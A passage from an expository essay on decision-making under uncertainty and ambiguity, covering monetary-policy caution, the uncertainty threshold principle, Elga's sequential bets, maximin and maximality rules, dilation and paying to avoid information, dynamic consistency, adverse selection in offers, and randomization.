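Dupraz and colleagues also find that the two banks match exactly in one standard model of how output affects inflation. In another, people learn of the disturbance only gradually, so the bank can hold back at first but eventually has to make the move it had tried to avoid. They conclude that society may do better to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though that person will respond too strongly to disturbances nobody foresaw. The argument depends on people anticipating the bank's behaviour,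 so Brainard's smaller response is still best when the disturbance is a surprise.

Philip Jefferson (2024), then Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, argues in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* that neither cautious nor forceful policy is right in general under uncertainty. He calls responding more strongly under uncertainty "anti-attenuation" and says that ambiguity aversion often leads to it. He singles out persistent inflation as a case where Bayesian and worst-case methods both tend to favour stronger policy, as they do in Barlevy's example.

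His historical examples support both waiting and acting quickly. In the late 1990s, Alan Greenspan repeatedly persuaded the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to wait one more meeting before raising rates. Unemployment was unusually low, but he suspected that productivity was growing fast enough to keep inflation down. The committee raised rates only once between 1996 and 1998, inflation fell below 2% and the economy added 9.3 million jobs. In the summer of 2008, the committee paused a series of rate cuts because inflation was rising. But after the financial crisis worsened abruptly that September, it quickly cut rates almost to zero.

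Jefferson describes Greenspan's approach as an implicit use of Brainard's logic, but the connection is loose. Greenspan was mainly unsure how much the economy could produce, not what interest rates do, and in Brainard's model uncertainty about what the economy can produce doesn't change the response. The option to wait for more data explains the decision better. In 2008, one reason for acting forcefully was that rates could not fall much below zero, so the committee might have had little room to respond later if it did too little at first. Federal Reserve economists Herbst, Nicolò and colleagues likewise write that managing risks becomes important when the risks are asymmetric. These episodes show how policymakers justify their decisions, but not how the alternatives would have turned out.

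### The uncertainty threshold principle

Some systems are too uncertain for any response to keep them under control. In Onatski and Stock's model of the US economy, no rule of the form they studied can guarantee stability if all the coefficients can vary over time by more than about 0.8 of their standard errors.

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, had found a sharper limit in a simple control problem. An error z changes from one period to the next according to

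next z = a · z − k · r,

where a and k take new random values in every period. The policymaker knows their means, variances and covariance, but past values don't help to predict future ones. The cost in each period is a weighted sum of z² and r², and the policymaker wants to minimize the expected total over an infinite future.

We can find the limit by asking how small the policymaker can make the next expected squared error. If r is g times the current error, the expected squared error changes by a factor of

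E[(a − g · k)²] = E[a²] − 2g · E[ak] + g² · E[k²].

This is smallest at g = E[ak]/E[k²], where it equals

G = E[a²] − (E[ak])²/E[k²].

An optimal policy exists exactly when G is below 1, according to *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977). If G is 1 or more, every policy has infinite expected total cost, so none is optimal.

If a is a fixed number, G becomes a² · s²/(m² + s²). The fraction is the share of a squared disturbance that remains on average after Brainard's best response. The system stays under control only if this share is small enough to offset the error's own growth. The table uses a = 1.2 and a mean effect of 1.

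| s | Response per unit of error | G | Growth factor with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.997 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.44 |

The limit lies just above s = 1.5. At s = 2, the expected squared error grows by about 15% a period even under the best response. *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) describes this as a loss of stability, in which the variance of the random effects is too large for any policy to keep the mean squared error bounded as the horizon grows.

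This limit on control is not a reason to abstain. Doing nothing multiplies the expected squared error by E[a²] each period, which is never smaller than G. If the best response can't stop the error from growing, inaction can't either. At s = 2, the expected squared error grows about 17-fold over 20 periods under the response in the table, and about 1,470-fold with no response.

Beyond the threshold, the infinite-horizon problem has no solution, but there is still a best policy for any finite number of periods. The loss under that policy grows exponentially with the number of periods. In the example, the best response is close to 0.24 per unit of error when the end is far away. A policymaker beyond the threshold needs a more predictable instrument or a less unstable system, and cannot get either by doing nothing.

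The expected square of the error can also grow while a typical error shrinks. If k is normally distributed with s = 2, a typical error under the same response shrinks by about 19% a period in the long run. The expected square still rises because, in rare sequences, the instrument repeatedly makes the error much larger. With no response, the error grows by 20% every period.

With discounting, an optimal policy can exist even when the expected squared error keeps growing. Ku and colleagues show that if the policymaker multiplies each later period's cost by a further factor β < 1, an optimal policy exists whenever G is below 1/β. With β = 0.8, the limit rises to 1.25, so the case with s = 2 has an optimal policy again. The expected squared error still grows by at least 15% a period under that policy, but the policymaker gives future errors so little weight that the total cost remains finite.

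## Series of bets and new information

A broker offers to sell a maximin investor the security at 1.9, and someone else offers to buy it from the investor at 2.3. Both prices are inside the no-trade range, so an investor who judges each offer alone refuses both, even though buying at 1.9 and selling at 2.3 would earn 0.4 for certain. If the offers arrive together, the investor can accept them as a bundle, like the person facing de Finetti and Savage's tickets. If they arrive one at a time, the result depends on the decision rule and on what the investor expects to do next.

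### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets like this to argue that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every claim. Suppose someone whose utility is linear in money puts the chance of H between 0.1 and 0.8. They are offered bet A and, right after deciding whether to take it, bet B.

| Bet | Gain if H | Gain if not H | Expected gain |
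|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +15 | −5 to +12.5 |
| B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 to +10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The person knows from the start that both offers are coming. They learn nothing about H in between and don't change their mind about it.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position accepts at least one of the bets. They needn't accept both, since someone who is nearly sure of H does better with B alone. But they can see in advance that refusing both will leave them 5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens.

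A person who assigns a single probability p to H always satisfies the premise. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

The rest of the argument tries to show that no acceptable rule gives the same guarantee to a person with a range of probabilities. Elga considers five kinds of rule:

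- *Permissive* rules, such as maximality and E-admissibility, allow either answer to each bet, so they allow the person to refuse both.
- *Strict* rules turn the range into exact prices. Under the midpoint rule, the person bets as if the chance of H were 0.45, and pays up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45 can't support a price of exactly $45 either.
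- *Narrowing* rules shrink the range after each choice. Refusing A leaves only the chances from 0.6 to 0.8, which make B attractive. But by the same logic, people who put on a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
- *Planning* rules require anyone who refuses A to form a plan to accept B, and then to keep to it.
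- *Sequence* rules allow the person to refuse either bet but not both in a row.

Elga argues against planning and sequence rules by comparing someone who has refused bet A and is now offered bet B with someone who is offered only B. The two have the same beliefs, care only about money and face the same possible gains and losses. He concludes that rationality can't require one of them to accept B while allowing the other to refuse it.

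If all five kinds fail, perfect rationality requires a single probability. It doesn't follow that everyone with the same evidence must have the same probability.

Elga admits that he has no further argument for the main premise, and asks readers to picture someone refusing both bets and judge for themselves. Isaac Levi's theory can allow this, and he accepted that consequence. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler points out that the usual ban on choosing an option that is worse in every state doesn't settle the matter, because the person decides about A and later about B, and never chooses between both bets and neither. This is correct, but the premise is still hard to reject when the person knows about both bets in advance and can collect 5 just by accepting both. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are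 too strong, and that people with a range of probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions without them.

### Reasoning backwards from the second bet

Elga originally thought that maximin, too, could allow a person to refuse both bets. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), where he credits Teddy Seidenfeld with finding the mistake and notes that Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found it independently. The mistake came from judging each bet alone, but a person who knows that they will follow maximin throughout can start with the last decision and work backwards.

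| Decision on A | Decision on B | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 5 |
| Accept | Refuse | −5 |
| Refuse | Accept | −7.5 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

Someone who already holds A will accept B, because the two bets together guarantee a gain of 5, while A alone has a worst case of −5. Someone who has refused A will also refuse B, because B alone has a worst case of −7.5, while refusing it leaves them with 0. When deciding on A, the person is therefore choosing between final totals of 5 and 0, so they accept A and then B. For the same reason, an investor who knows that the offer of 2.3 is coming will buy the security at 1.9.

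The person now accepts B after accepting A, although they would refuse B on its own. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why Elga's objection to sequence rules doesn't apply here. Holding A changes B's effect on the person's total, just as buying the security hedged the investor whose income was lower in state H.

Chandler proves that this works for any range of probabilities. If the lowest plausible chance of H is above 0.4, B is favourable under every model, so someone who refused A will accept B. If the lowest chance is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a worst-case expected total of at most 0, while accepting A guarantees an expected total of at least 5, because the person can then accept B too. The proof assumes that the person knows their own beliefs, is certain they won't change, remembers the first decision and is sure of choosing rationally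 later.

A maximin bettor who isn't told in advance about the second offer refuses A and then B, and so misses the 5. A person with a single probability would still accept at least one bet, though they might lose on it.

### Why maximality doesn't pass the test

The backward argument fails for maximality because this rule doesn't determine whether the person will accept B. After accepting A, they can accept B for a guaranteed gain of 5, or refuse it and have an expected gain between −5 and 12.5. Neither choice is better under every model, so both are permissible. Both are also permissible after refusing A.

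Suppose the person thinks they are equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever they do about A. If the chance of H is 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 on average and refusing it is worth 5, so they may refuse A. When B is offered, they may refuse that too, because it has an expected loss of 7.5 if the chance of H is 0.1. Chandler uses an argument of this kind to show that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can all lead a person to refuse both bets, even when they know in advance which bets they will be offered.

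If the person could choose a whole plan at the start, maximality would rule out refusing both bets, because accepting both is 5 better under every model. Anyone who follows the rule therefore has a reason to choose a plan and keep to it. Elga doesn't think this reason still applies at the second offer, when the person gains nothing by keeping to the plan.

Maximality allows a person to miss the 5, but inertia makes them certain to miss it if the status quo is whatever they hold at the time. If they accepted A, they would then keep it and refuse B, because neither A alone nor A with B is better under every model. Foreseeing this, they compare A alone with nothing, can't rank the two, and refuse A. They then refuse B as well.

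### When people can't predict their own bets

Mahtani agrees with Elga that refusing both bets would be irrational, but she doesn't think maximin explains why. Suppose you can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You might waver and then decide on a whim, and could easily have decided the other way. She considers this instability a mark of having a range of probabilities. People who bet on a whim can't predict how they will respond to bet B, so they can't reason backwards from that response.

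She thinks a satisfactory rule must allow for unstable betting and still rule out refusing both bets. Maximin rules out refusing both only by assuming that the person's bets are stable. She thinks planning and sequence rules might meet both demands, if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

This objection seems stronger against maximin as a description of people than as advice. An investor who has adopted the rule, or a fund that has written it into its mandate, can predict what the rule will require when the next bet is offered. Mahtani leaves open whether maximin could still serve as a simplified model, but a simplified model can't guarantee that a real person will accept both bets.

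Sarah Moss compares the person to someone in a moral dilemma. On her view, when they act, they identify with one precise probability from their range, and the range doesn't determine which. Someone who identifies with 0.7 refuses A and accepts B. But if they identify with 0.7 for the first decision and 0.3 for the second, they refuse both. Elga's setup excludes any change of mind about H, so it rules out this case only if moving from 0.7 to 0.3 counts as a change of mind when the range itself stays the same.

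Moss found another problem with the midpoint rule, which Elga reports in his correction. People who follow the rule don't always bet like someone with a single probability function. For example, someone who knows nothing about a three-horse race might put each horse's chance of winning between 0 and 1. They would then value a ticket on each horse at half its prize, although only one horse can win.

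### Paying not to know

New information creates a different difficulty, which maximin handles worse than maximality does. Suppose a fair coin has landed but is still covered. A bet on heads gains 11 if the coin is heads and loses 10 if it is tails. Its expected gain is 0.5, so a maximin bettor with linear utility accepts it.

Before the bettor decides, someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. They look at the coin and the ball, and offer to say whether the two "match", meaning heads with black or tails with white. Let b be the chance of black, which the bettor puts between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance of a match is

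0.5 · b + 0.5 · (1 − b) = 0.5,

whatever b is. But the chance of heads given a match is b, and the chance of heads given no match is 1 − b. After either announcement, the chance of heads has spread from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

The bet now has an expected gain between −7.9 and +8.9, so a maximin bettor declines it whichever announcement they hear. They can foresee that without the announcement they will bet and expect to gain 0.5, and that with it they will decline and gain nothing. They would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to hear it. Elga's correction credits Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

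This never happens to someone with a single probability. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower such a person's expected utility if they update by the usual rule. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why in *Can free evidence be bad?* Someone who learns the evidence before choosing can pick the best option for each possible piece of evidence, instead of the one option that is best on average. If the bettor were sure that b was 0.9, they would bet after a match and decline otherwise, for an expected gain of 4.45 instead of 0.5 without the evidence. If they were sure that b was 0.1, they would do the reverse and also expect 4.45.

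So someone who trusted any one model in the bettor's plausible set would not expect the announcement to harm them. But how they should interpret it depends on the model. A match is strong evidence for heads if most of the balls are black, and for tails if most are white.

The bettor would do better to decide in advance. The table shows the plans they could make before hearing the announcement.

| Plan | Expected gain |
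|---|---|
| Bet whatever the announcement is | 0.5 |
| Bet only after a match | −3.95 to +4.45 |
| Bet only after no match | −3.95 to +4.45 |
| Never bet | 0 |

Under maximin, the best plan is to bet whichever announcement is made, because the errors in reading the two announcements offset each other. The bettor loses this hedge after hearing the announcement. An investor who has placed a limit order loses a similar hedge when they learn the price and reconsider. A bettor who can place the bet first, or leave binding instructions to place it, has no reason to avoid the information.

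Bradley and Steele's example works the same way. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and the bettor knows only that ten of the twenty are black. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on the marble drawn from it gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white. The bet's expected gain is 1 until the bettor learns which urn the coin selected, and then it could be anything from −1 to 3. A maximin bettor would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

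Bradley and Steele favor permissive rules. Under maximality, someone who hears the announcement may still bet, so they aren't certain to lose by listening. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality may permit paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. Adding inertia removes this advantage. Bewley's bettor foresees that they will decline to bet after the announcement, so they would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing it, just like the maximin bettor.

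A maximin bettor collects the sure 5 from Elga's bets but has to avoid some free information. A bettor who follows maximality never has to avoid free information but may miss out on the sure 5.

### Sunk costs and abandoned plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such results a reason to reject the whole approach. They test whether a choice is rational by asking whether a person would still stand by it after seeing an analysis of its consequences. They argue that Ellsberg's choices may pass this test when each is made alone, but not when people make several decisions and receive information between them.

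Their main example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person can first pay S for a bet that wins 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow. If it isn't, they bet on black or red for a prize of 10. A maximin bettor values the four possible plans as follows.

| Plan | Wins 10 on | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
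| Don't pay, then bet on black | Black | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | Red | 0 |
| Pay, then bet on black | Black or yellow | 3.33 − S |
| Pay, then bet on red | Red or yellow | 6.67 − S |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on red if S is 3, and to keep the money and bet on black if S is 4. If the ball isn't yellow, a person who follows their plan bets on red if they paid and on black if they didn't, even though the two situations differ only in money they can't get back. Economics students are taught to ignore such *sunk costs*.

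The person can avoid this by applying maximin again after the announcement. The chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red between 0 and 2/3, so they bet on black whether or not they paid. But they then abandon the plan that made paying worthwhile. People who don't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for the option to bet on red later, then bet on black, which they could have done without the fee.

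People who do foresee it avoid the information. Suppose they already have the prize on yellow and can choose between black and red either before or after the announcement. Choosing red beforehand is worth 6.67. If they wait, they will choose black, and evaluated before the announcement, that plan is worth only 3.33. They would therefore pay up to 3.33 not to hear the announcement.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another solution, which is to update beliefs so that the original plan still looks best. A person who paid 3 would discard every model in which the initial chance of red was below 1/6, while someone who hadn't paid would keep those models despite receiving the same information about the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

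They also reject a comparison between avoiding information and other ways of restricting one's own future choices. A smoker may reasonably flush away cigarettes, because reflection can't remove an addiction. But someone whose method of handling uncertainty leads them to avoid free data can change that method.

### Siniscalchi's and Hill's replies

In his reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, accepts the examples but not the verdict. Nobody can keep all three of the following:

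- the full range of attitudes to ambiguity, including Ellsberg's choices
- *consequentialism*, which means judging each decision only by what can still happen
- *dynamic consistency*, which means being willing to carry out the plan that looked best at the start

Giving up consequentialism means letting past costs affect later choices. Siniscalchi shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about this but sees no contradiction in it. He agrees with them that failing to foresee one's own change of plan is irrational.

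On Siniscalchi's account, a person who gives up dynamic consistency weighs the facts they would learn from the announcement against the ability to hold themselves to their plan, which they lose by hearing it. They don't dislike information as such. If they could commit to a plan in advance, information would never hurt, because they could always commit to ignoring it. Siniscalchi also describes a case in which losing the ability to commit cancels only part of the value of information.

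This explains the behaviour well, and the coin example supports it, since a bettor who can place the bet in advance loses nothing by listening. It is less convincing as a complete defence. A bettor who understands that betting regardless is the best plan, but can't bring themselves to follow it, loses 0.5 because their own decisions conflict. Siniscalchi replies that if people have reflected on their preferences and kept them, a theorist who objects is only expressing a taste for consistency. But two reflective people can still lose different amounts of money, and that difference doesn't depend on the theorist's taste.

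Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict rests on a mistake about what people expect to learn. His example is an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. She knows that the chance of a regular result is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn exactly whether the result is bad. But she may think that the company could also report something else, or nothing. Her present preferences then reflect plans for all these possibilities and needn't match her preferences after one particular report.

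Hill proves that if a person really is sure she will hear one of a fixed list of reports, dynamic consistency requires her plausible set to be *rectangular*. This means that the set contains every combination of plausible chances for the reports with the beliefs she might hold after each one. Such a set doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's case. Hill also concludes that a consistent person turns down information only when accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, so the information isn't really free.

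A drawback of rectangularity in the coin example is that the bettor must treat a coin they know to be fair as possibly biased, only because someone is about to make an announcement about it. The chance of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9 after a match, and in the same range after no match. In the original set, these two chances always add up to 1, because they are b and 1 − b. A rectangular set allows every combination of the two, so it includes a model in which the chance of heads is 0.1 after either announcement, and therefore 0.1 overall. With this model in the set, the bettor declines the bet from the start and has nothing to gain by avoiding the announcement.

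Hill's account seems right for people who don't know what they will learn, as is the case in many real decisions. But when the bettor knows both the coin and the exact announcement, the account restores consistency by discarding something the bettor knows.

### Data that only a bettor sees

Abstaining has another drawback when people learn only by acting. A lender who refuses every applicant of a certain kind never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. If the lender refuses them for lack of data, it will still lack that data for as long as it keeps refusing. A gambler who sits out the first 380 even-money bets, by contrast, can still record how they turned out.

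Suppose an investor can buy the security at 2 but can't sell it short, and the chance of H is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Buying one unit as a trial reveals the true chance, after which the investor may buy up to 100 more. If the chance is 0.7, the investor buys all 100, and the 101 units together have an expected gain of 40.4. If it is 0.4, the investor stops after the trial, with an expected loss of 0.2.

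A maximin investor refuses the trial, because a worst case of −0.2 is worse than 0. Allowing more purchases later wouldn't change this. If the chance is 0.4, every purchase loses 0.2 on average, so any plan that involves buying has a negative worst case. The investor gives up a possible gain of 40.4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2, without learning which of the two to expect.

Someone with a single set of odds can be much more pessimistic and still run the trial. Suppose they think it 90% likely that the chance of H is 0.4 and 10% likely that it is 0.7. A single purchase then has an expected loss of 0.14, but the trial has an expected gain of 0.9 · (−0.2) + 0.1 · 40.4, or about 3.9. A person who minimizes maximum regret also runs the trial, since their maximum regret is 0.2 if they run it and 40.4 if they never buy. Maximality permits both running the trial and refusing it, and with inertia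 the investor again stays out.

According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, information is usually worth more when a person's beliefs are less resilient, because new evidence is then more likely to change them. If so, maximin tends to discourage costly trials when they are most useful. An investor can avoid this by setting aside a fixed budget for trials, but maximin gives no reason to do so in this example.

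Even free data may not help if the plausible set is too wide at the start. Suppose the investor has watched the security 100 times and seen H 60 times. We can describe each initial opinion about the chance of H as a number of imaginary earlier observations. If no opinion counts for more than two observations, the chance of H could initially be anything from 0 to 1, but after the data it lies between 0.59 and 0.61. If opinions can count for any number of observations, one of them is equivalent to having already seen L a million times and still puts the chance of H near 0 after the data, while another puts it near 1. No finite amount of data narrows this set enough for a maximin investor to buy at 2, so for data to help, the investor has to rule out opinions that count for too many observations before seeing any.

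## Reasons to decline that need only one probability

An investor with a single probability for H will trade at every price but one, as long as they learn nothing from the offer. Real offers often carry information, and an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can then refuse many trades.

### When the offer is evidence

Suppose an investor puts the chance of H at 0.55, and a stranger offers to sell them the security at 2. There is a chance k that the stranger already knows the outcome. A stranger who knows sells only if H is false, and one who doesn't know always makes the offer. The chance that H is true and the offer arrives is then 0.55(1 − k), and the chance that H is false and the offer arrives is 0.45. By Bayes' rule, the chance of H given the offer is

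0.55(1 − k) / (0.55(1 − k) + 0.45).

This falls to 0.5 when k is 2/11. An 18% chance that the stranger knows the outcome therefore removes the investor's whole edge.

Less suspicion is enough to remove the edge if ignorant strangers rarely offer bets. If they offer bets only one time in ten, while informed strangers with something to gain always do, a k of about 2% is enough.

The same reasoning applies when the stranger offers to buy, because an informed buyer appears only if H is true. The investor then has separate buying and selling prices. The table again assumes that ignorant strangers always make the offer.

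| Chance that the stranger knows | Investor buys below | Investor sells above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10% | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| 18% | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 1.92 | 2.27 |
| 46% | 1.80 | 2.39 |

The last row nearly matches the range from 1.8 to 2.4 over which the maximin investor stays out. Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* cites Stephen Morris's 1997 argument that such a gap is consistent with expected utility when other people have private information.

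An investor who declines such an offer reveals little about what they believed beforehand. Someone can reasonably put the probability of heads on a covered coin at 0.5 and still refuse to bet against a person who has peeked and gets to choose a side. A person who expects a refusal can also exploit this suspicion by offering a bet they would lose, just to look well informed.

### A habit learned from informed opponents

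Suspicion can also produce Ellsberg's choices. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance s that the owner of the urn has rigged it against whichever ambiguous bet is on offer, with no black balls for bet II and no yellow ones for bet III. If the urn isn't rigged, they consider black and yellow equally likely. Overall, bet II wins with probability (1 − s)/3, compared with 1/3 for bet I, and bet III wins with probability (2 − s)/3, compared with 2/3 for bet IV. Any positive s therefore leads to the common choices of bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III.

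The amount people would pay to switch bets is more informative. With a $100 prize and linear utility, this person would pay up to about $33 times s, the probability they assign to cheating, to hold bet I instead of bet II. A maximin bettor who considers every mixture of black and yellow would pay up to the full $33. Someone who would pay at most $5 could be assigning a 15% chance to cheating.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the wariness of people in experiments to habit rather than to a sound calculation about cheating. They argue that people learn this habit outside the laboratory, where opponents can often influence the odds or know more than they do, and then mistakenly apply it to an urn that nobody is manipulating. They credit the game theorist Roger Myerson with observing that people usually offer bets when they have special information, so subjects may respond to that familiar situation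 instead of the one the experimenter describes.

On this view, not knowing the "true" probability matters mainly when somebody else knows more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein draw on the mathematician Émile Borel, who thought we could speak of an event's probability when all the best-informed people agree on it. They also cite Richard Zeckhauser, who advises investors to compare their knowledge with the other side's when the odds are hard to assess. He suspects that investors are too bold when the other side knows more and too timid when both sides are ignorant.

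The advice is useful, but the habit explanation is hard to test. Ambiguity-averse choices can generally be described as those of a player facing an opponent who sets the odds, so we can rarely tell from a single set of choices whether a person is misapplying a habit or dislikes ambiguity. The habit explanation makes a distinct prediction only about what happens when circumstances change, such as when people come to understand that there is no opponent.

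### A coin of unknown weighting

Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and nobody knows which. A person can pay 0.50 to guess the next toss and receive 1.10 if the guess is right. Someone who considers the two biases equally likely assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and plays, expecting to gain 0.05. A maximin bettor declines because either guess could have only a 40% chance of winning, for an expected loss of 0.06.

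As with Elga's two bets, any single probability makes at least one of the guesses attractive. Both bettors would buy the pair, which costs 1.00 and always pays 1.10.

Bayesian critics of maximin argue that sensible caution doesn't need a new decision rule. They would account for possible dishonesty by the person offering the game in the probabilities, and for the harm of losing in the utilities. For instance, if the stakes are multiplied by 10,000, a bettor gains 6,000 or loses 5,000 on each guess. With log utility and even odds, a bettor with wealth below 30,000 declines either guess alone but accepts the pair, which gains 1,000 for certain. At the original stakes, the same bettor accepts a single guess if their wealth is above 3.

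Risk-averse people who bet repeatedly also have a reason to care how well they know the odds. Someone who guesses heads for 100 tosses, all in advance, will be right 50 times on average with either a fair coin or the coin of unknown weighting, but the standard deviation is 5 with the fair coin and about 11 with the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention a similar explanation of Ellsberg's choices by Yoram Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp, in which people think of a single draw as one of several. But the larger spread only leads a risk-averse person to stake less, not to refuse a small bet.

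Second, the critics argue that maximin isn't cautious in the ordinary sense. Suppose a person faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and chooses one of two drawers. Payoffs are in utility, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% chance of 99,300, otherwise −1,000 | The same gamble |
| B | 2 for certain | 10 for certain |

Drawer A is worth 3 on average in either box, and drawer B could be worth only 2, so a maximin chooser takes A and loses 1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A defender can reply that an expected utility maximizer who knew they faced box 1 would also take A, and that maximin protects against error about the model, not against bad luck under a known model. The reply is correct, but a defender who makes it gives up the most intuitive argument for maximin, that it spares people from disaster.

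A maximin bettor can also require very long odds. Suppose one tennis player beats another 99 times in 100, but the bettor doesn't know which of the two is better and may back either at 2 to 1. Someone who gives each player a probability of one half expects to gain half the stake. A maximin bettor refuses, and would want more than 99 to 1. If the match is already over and the bettor considers probabilities of 0 and 1 for each player, no odds are good enough.

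Defenders have a good answer to the last case. A plausible set should contain the opinions that the evidence supports, and the fact that a match is over does not justify certainty about who won. The 99-to-1 case remains unresolved, because both opinions fit the evidence and the bettor must decide whether to average them or guard against the worse one. The critics consider any line between these two kinds of doubt arbitrary, but accept that maximin may help overconfident people.

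The defenders can also question the Bayesian's gain of 0.05, which depends on the two weightings being equally likely. If nine out of ten such coins favour tails, someone who guesses heads wins only 42% of the time and loses about 0.04 per game. If nobody knows how the coin was made, the defenders can fairly ask what justifies treating the weightings as equally likely.

### Letting a fair coin choose

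A bettor with no opinion about the weighting can still win half the time by tossing a separate, fair coin and guessing whatever it shows. This removes the ambiguity, as the toss between black and yellow does in Ellsberg's urn. The expected gain is now 0.05 under both weightings, so it is positive even in the worst case, and a maximin bettor should apparently play.

Howard Raiffa raised this kind of difficulty in 1961, in a reply to Ellsberg. In his example, someone prefers bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, and a fair coin decides which of the two choices counts. One plan gives them bet I on heads and bet IV on tails. Another gives them bet II on heads and bet III on tails. The first plan gives them the bet they prefer however the coin lands. Yet for each colour of ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both plans win half the time whatever the urn contains.

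The toss also protects a suspicious bettor. Knowing the weighting doesn't help an opponent if the bettor chooses the side and the opponent can't predict the choice.

Raiffa's argument has less force against abstention in ordinary markets. A fair toss between two bets is worth half as much, on average, as holding both, so its average gain is guaranteed to be positive only if holding both guarantees a profit. The coin game meets this condition, because the organizer loses 0.10 to anyone who buys both guesses. In the market, buying and shorting the security together at a price of 2 earns nothing, so a toss between them is no better on average than staying out. If the dealer's selling price is higher than their buying price, the toss loses money on average.

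Copying an earlier toss of the weighted coin works even better than copying a toss of a fair one. Under either weighting, the bettor wins with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, for an expected gain of 0.072. But the bettor has to commit to copying the toss before seeing it. Both weightings are still plausible afterward, so a maximin bettor who sees the toss and then decides afresh declines.

### Before or after the uncertain event

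The fair coin helps a maximin bettor only if they evaluate the guess and the toss together. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish randomizing after the uncertain event from randomizing before it. If the bettor tosses the fair coin after the weighted coin has landed, they have a 50% chance of winning whichever way it landed, so the weighting doesn't matter. If they toss the fair coin first, they are left with a guess of heads or tails, and either guess is as ambiguous as before.

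In the standard extension of maximin to both kinds of toss, the value of an early toss is the average of the worst cases that follow it. Here both worst cases are −0.06, so the bettor declines. With a late toss, the value is +0.05. The distinction between early and late tosses also answers Raiffa's version for the urn. With an early toss, the average worst-case chance is 1/2 for his first plan and only 1/6 for his second. With a late toss, the worst-case chance is 1/2 for both.

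Other models treat an early toss as a hedge. Akita and Nakamura discuss one by Ke and Zhang, which includes an earlier model by Saito as a special case. In Ke and Zhang's model, the decision-maker uses the same pessimistic view of the probabilities for both results of the toss. If each view is a single probability, the early toss in the coin game is also worth +0.05. The bettor prefers tossing to declining, but once the fair coin has landed, they would rather decline than make the resulting guess. They therefore need to commit in advance to making that guess, which brings back the dynamic objections to maximin.

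Akita and Nakamura propose that people may dislike tossing a coin to choose between two bets before the outcomes are known. Suppose someone unfamiliar with Athens and Beijing could bet on the temperature in either city. If a coin decides between the bets, both temperatures matter before the toss, and the person still ends up with an ambiguous bet. In Akita and Nakamura's model, people can adopt a more encouraging set of probabilities, sometimes with mental effort, but they must use the same set for the whole gamble. In one example, a bet on an event and a bet against it are each worth 0.5, but an early toss between them is worth only 0.25.

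The order of two independent tosses seems unimportant in itself, since the bettor's chance of winning, calculated at the start, is 0.5 either way. The bettor's ability to withdraw after seeing the fair coin seems to be what matters in practice. A bettor who hands over a sealed instruction to follow the fair coin has the hedge whichever coin lands first.

### Errors in a single estimate

A person with one probability may also worry that it is a poor estimate. Aldous and Bruss study a gambler who treats their estimate as exact and stakes the full Kelly amount whenever it looks favourable. Let 0.5 + δ be the true chance of winning an even-money bet, and let the estimate miss it by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small stakes, expected growth per bet is approximately

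2(δ² − σ²) · Φ(δ/σ) + 2σδ · φ(δ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. The table gives this growth, and adds the same calculation for a gambler who stakes half as much.

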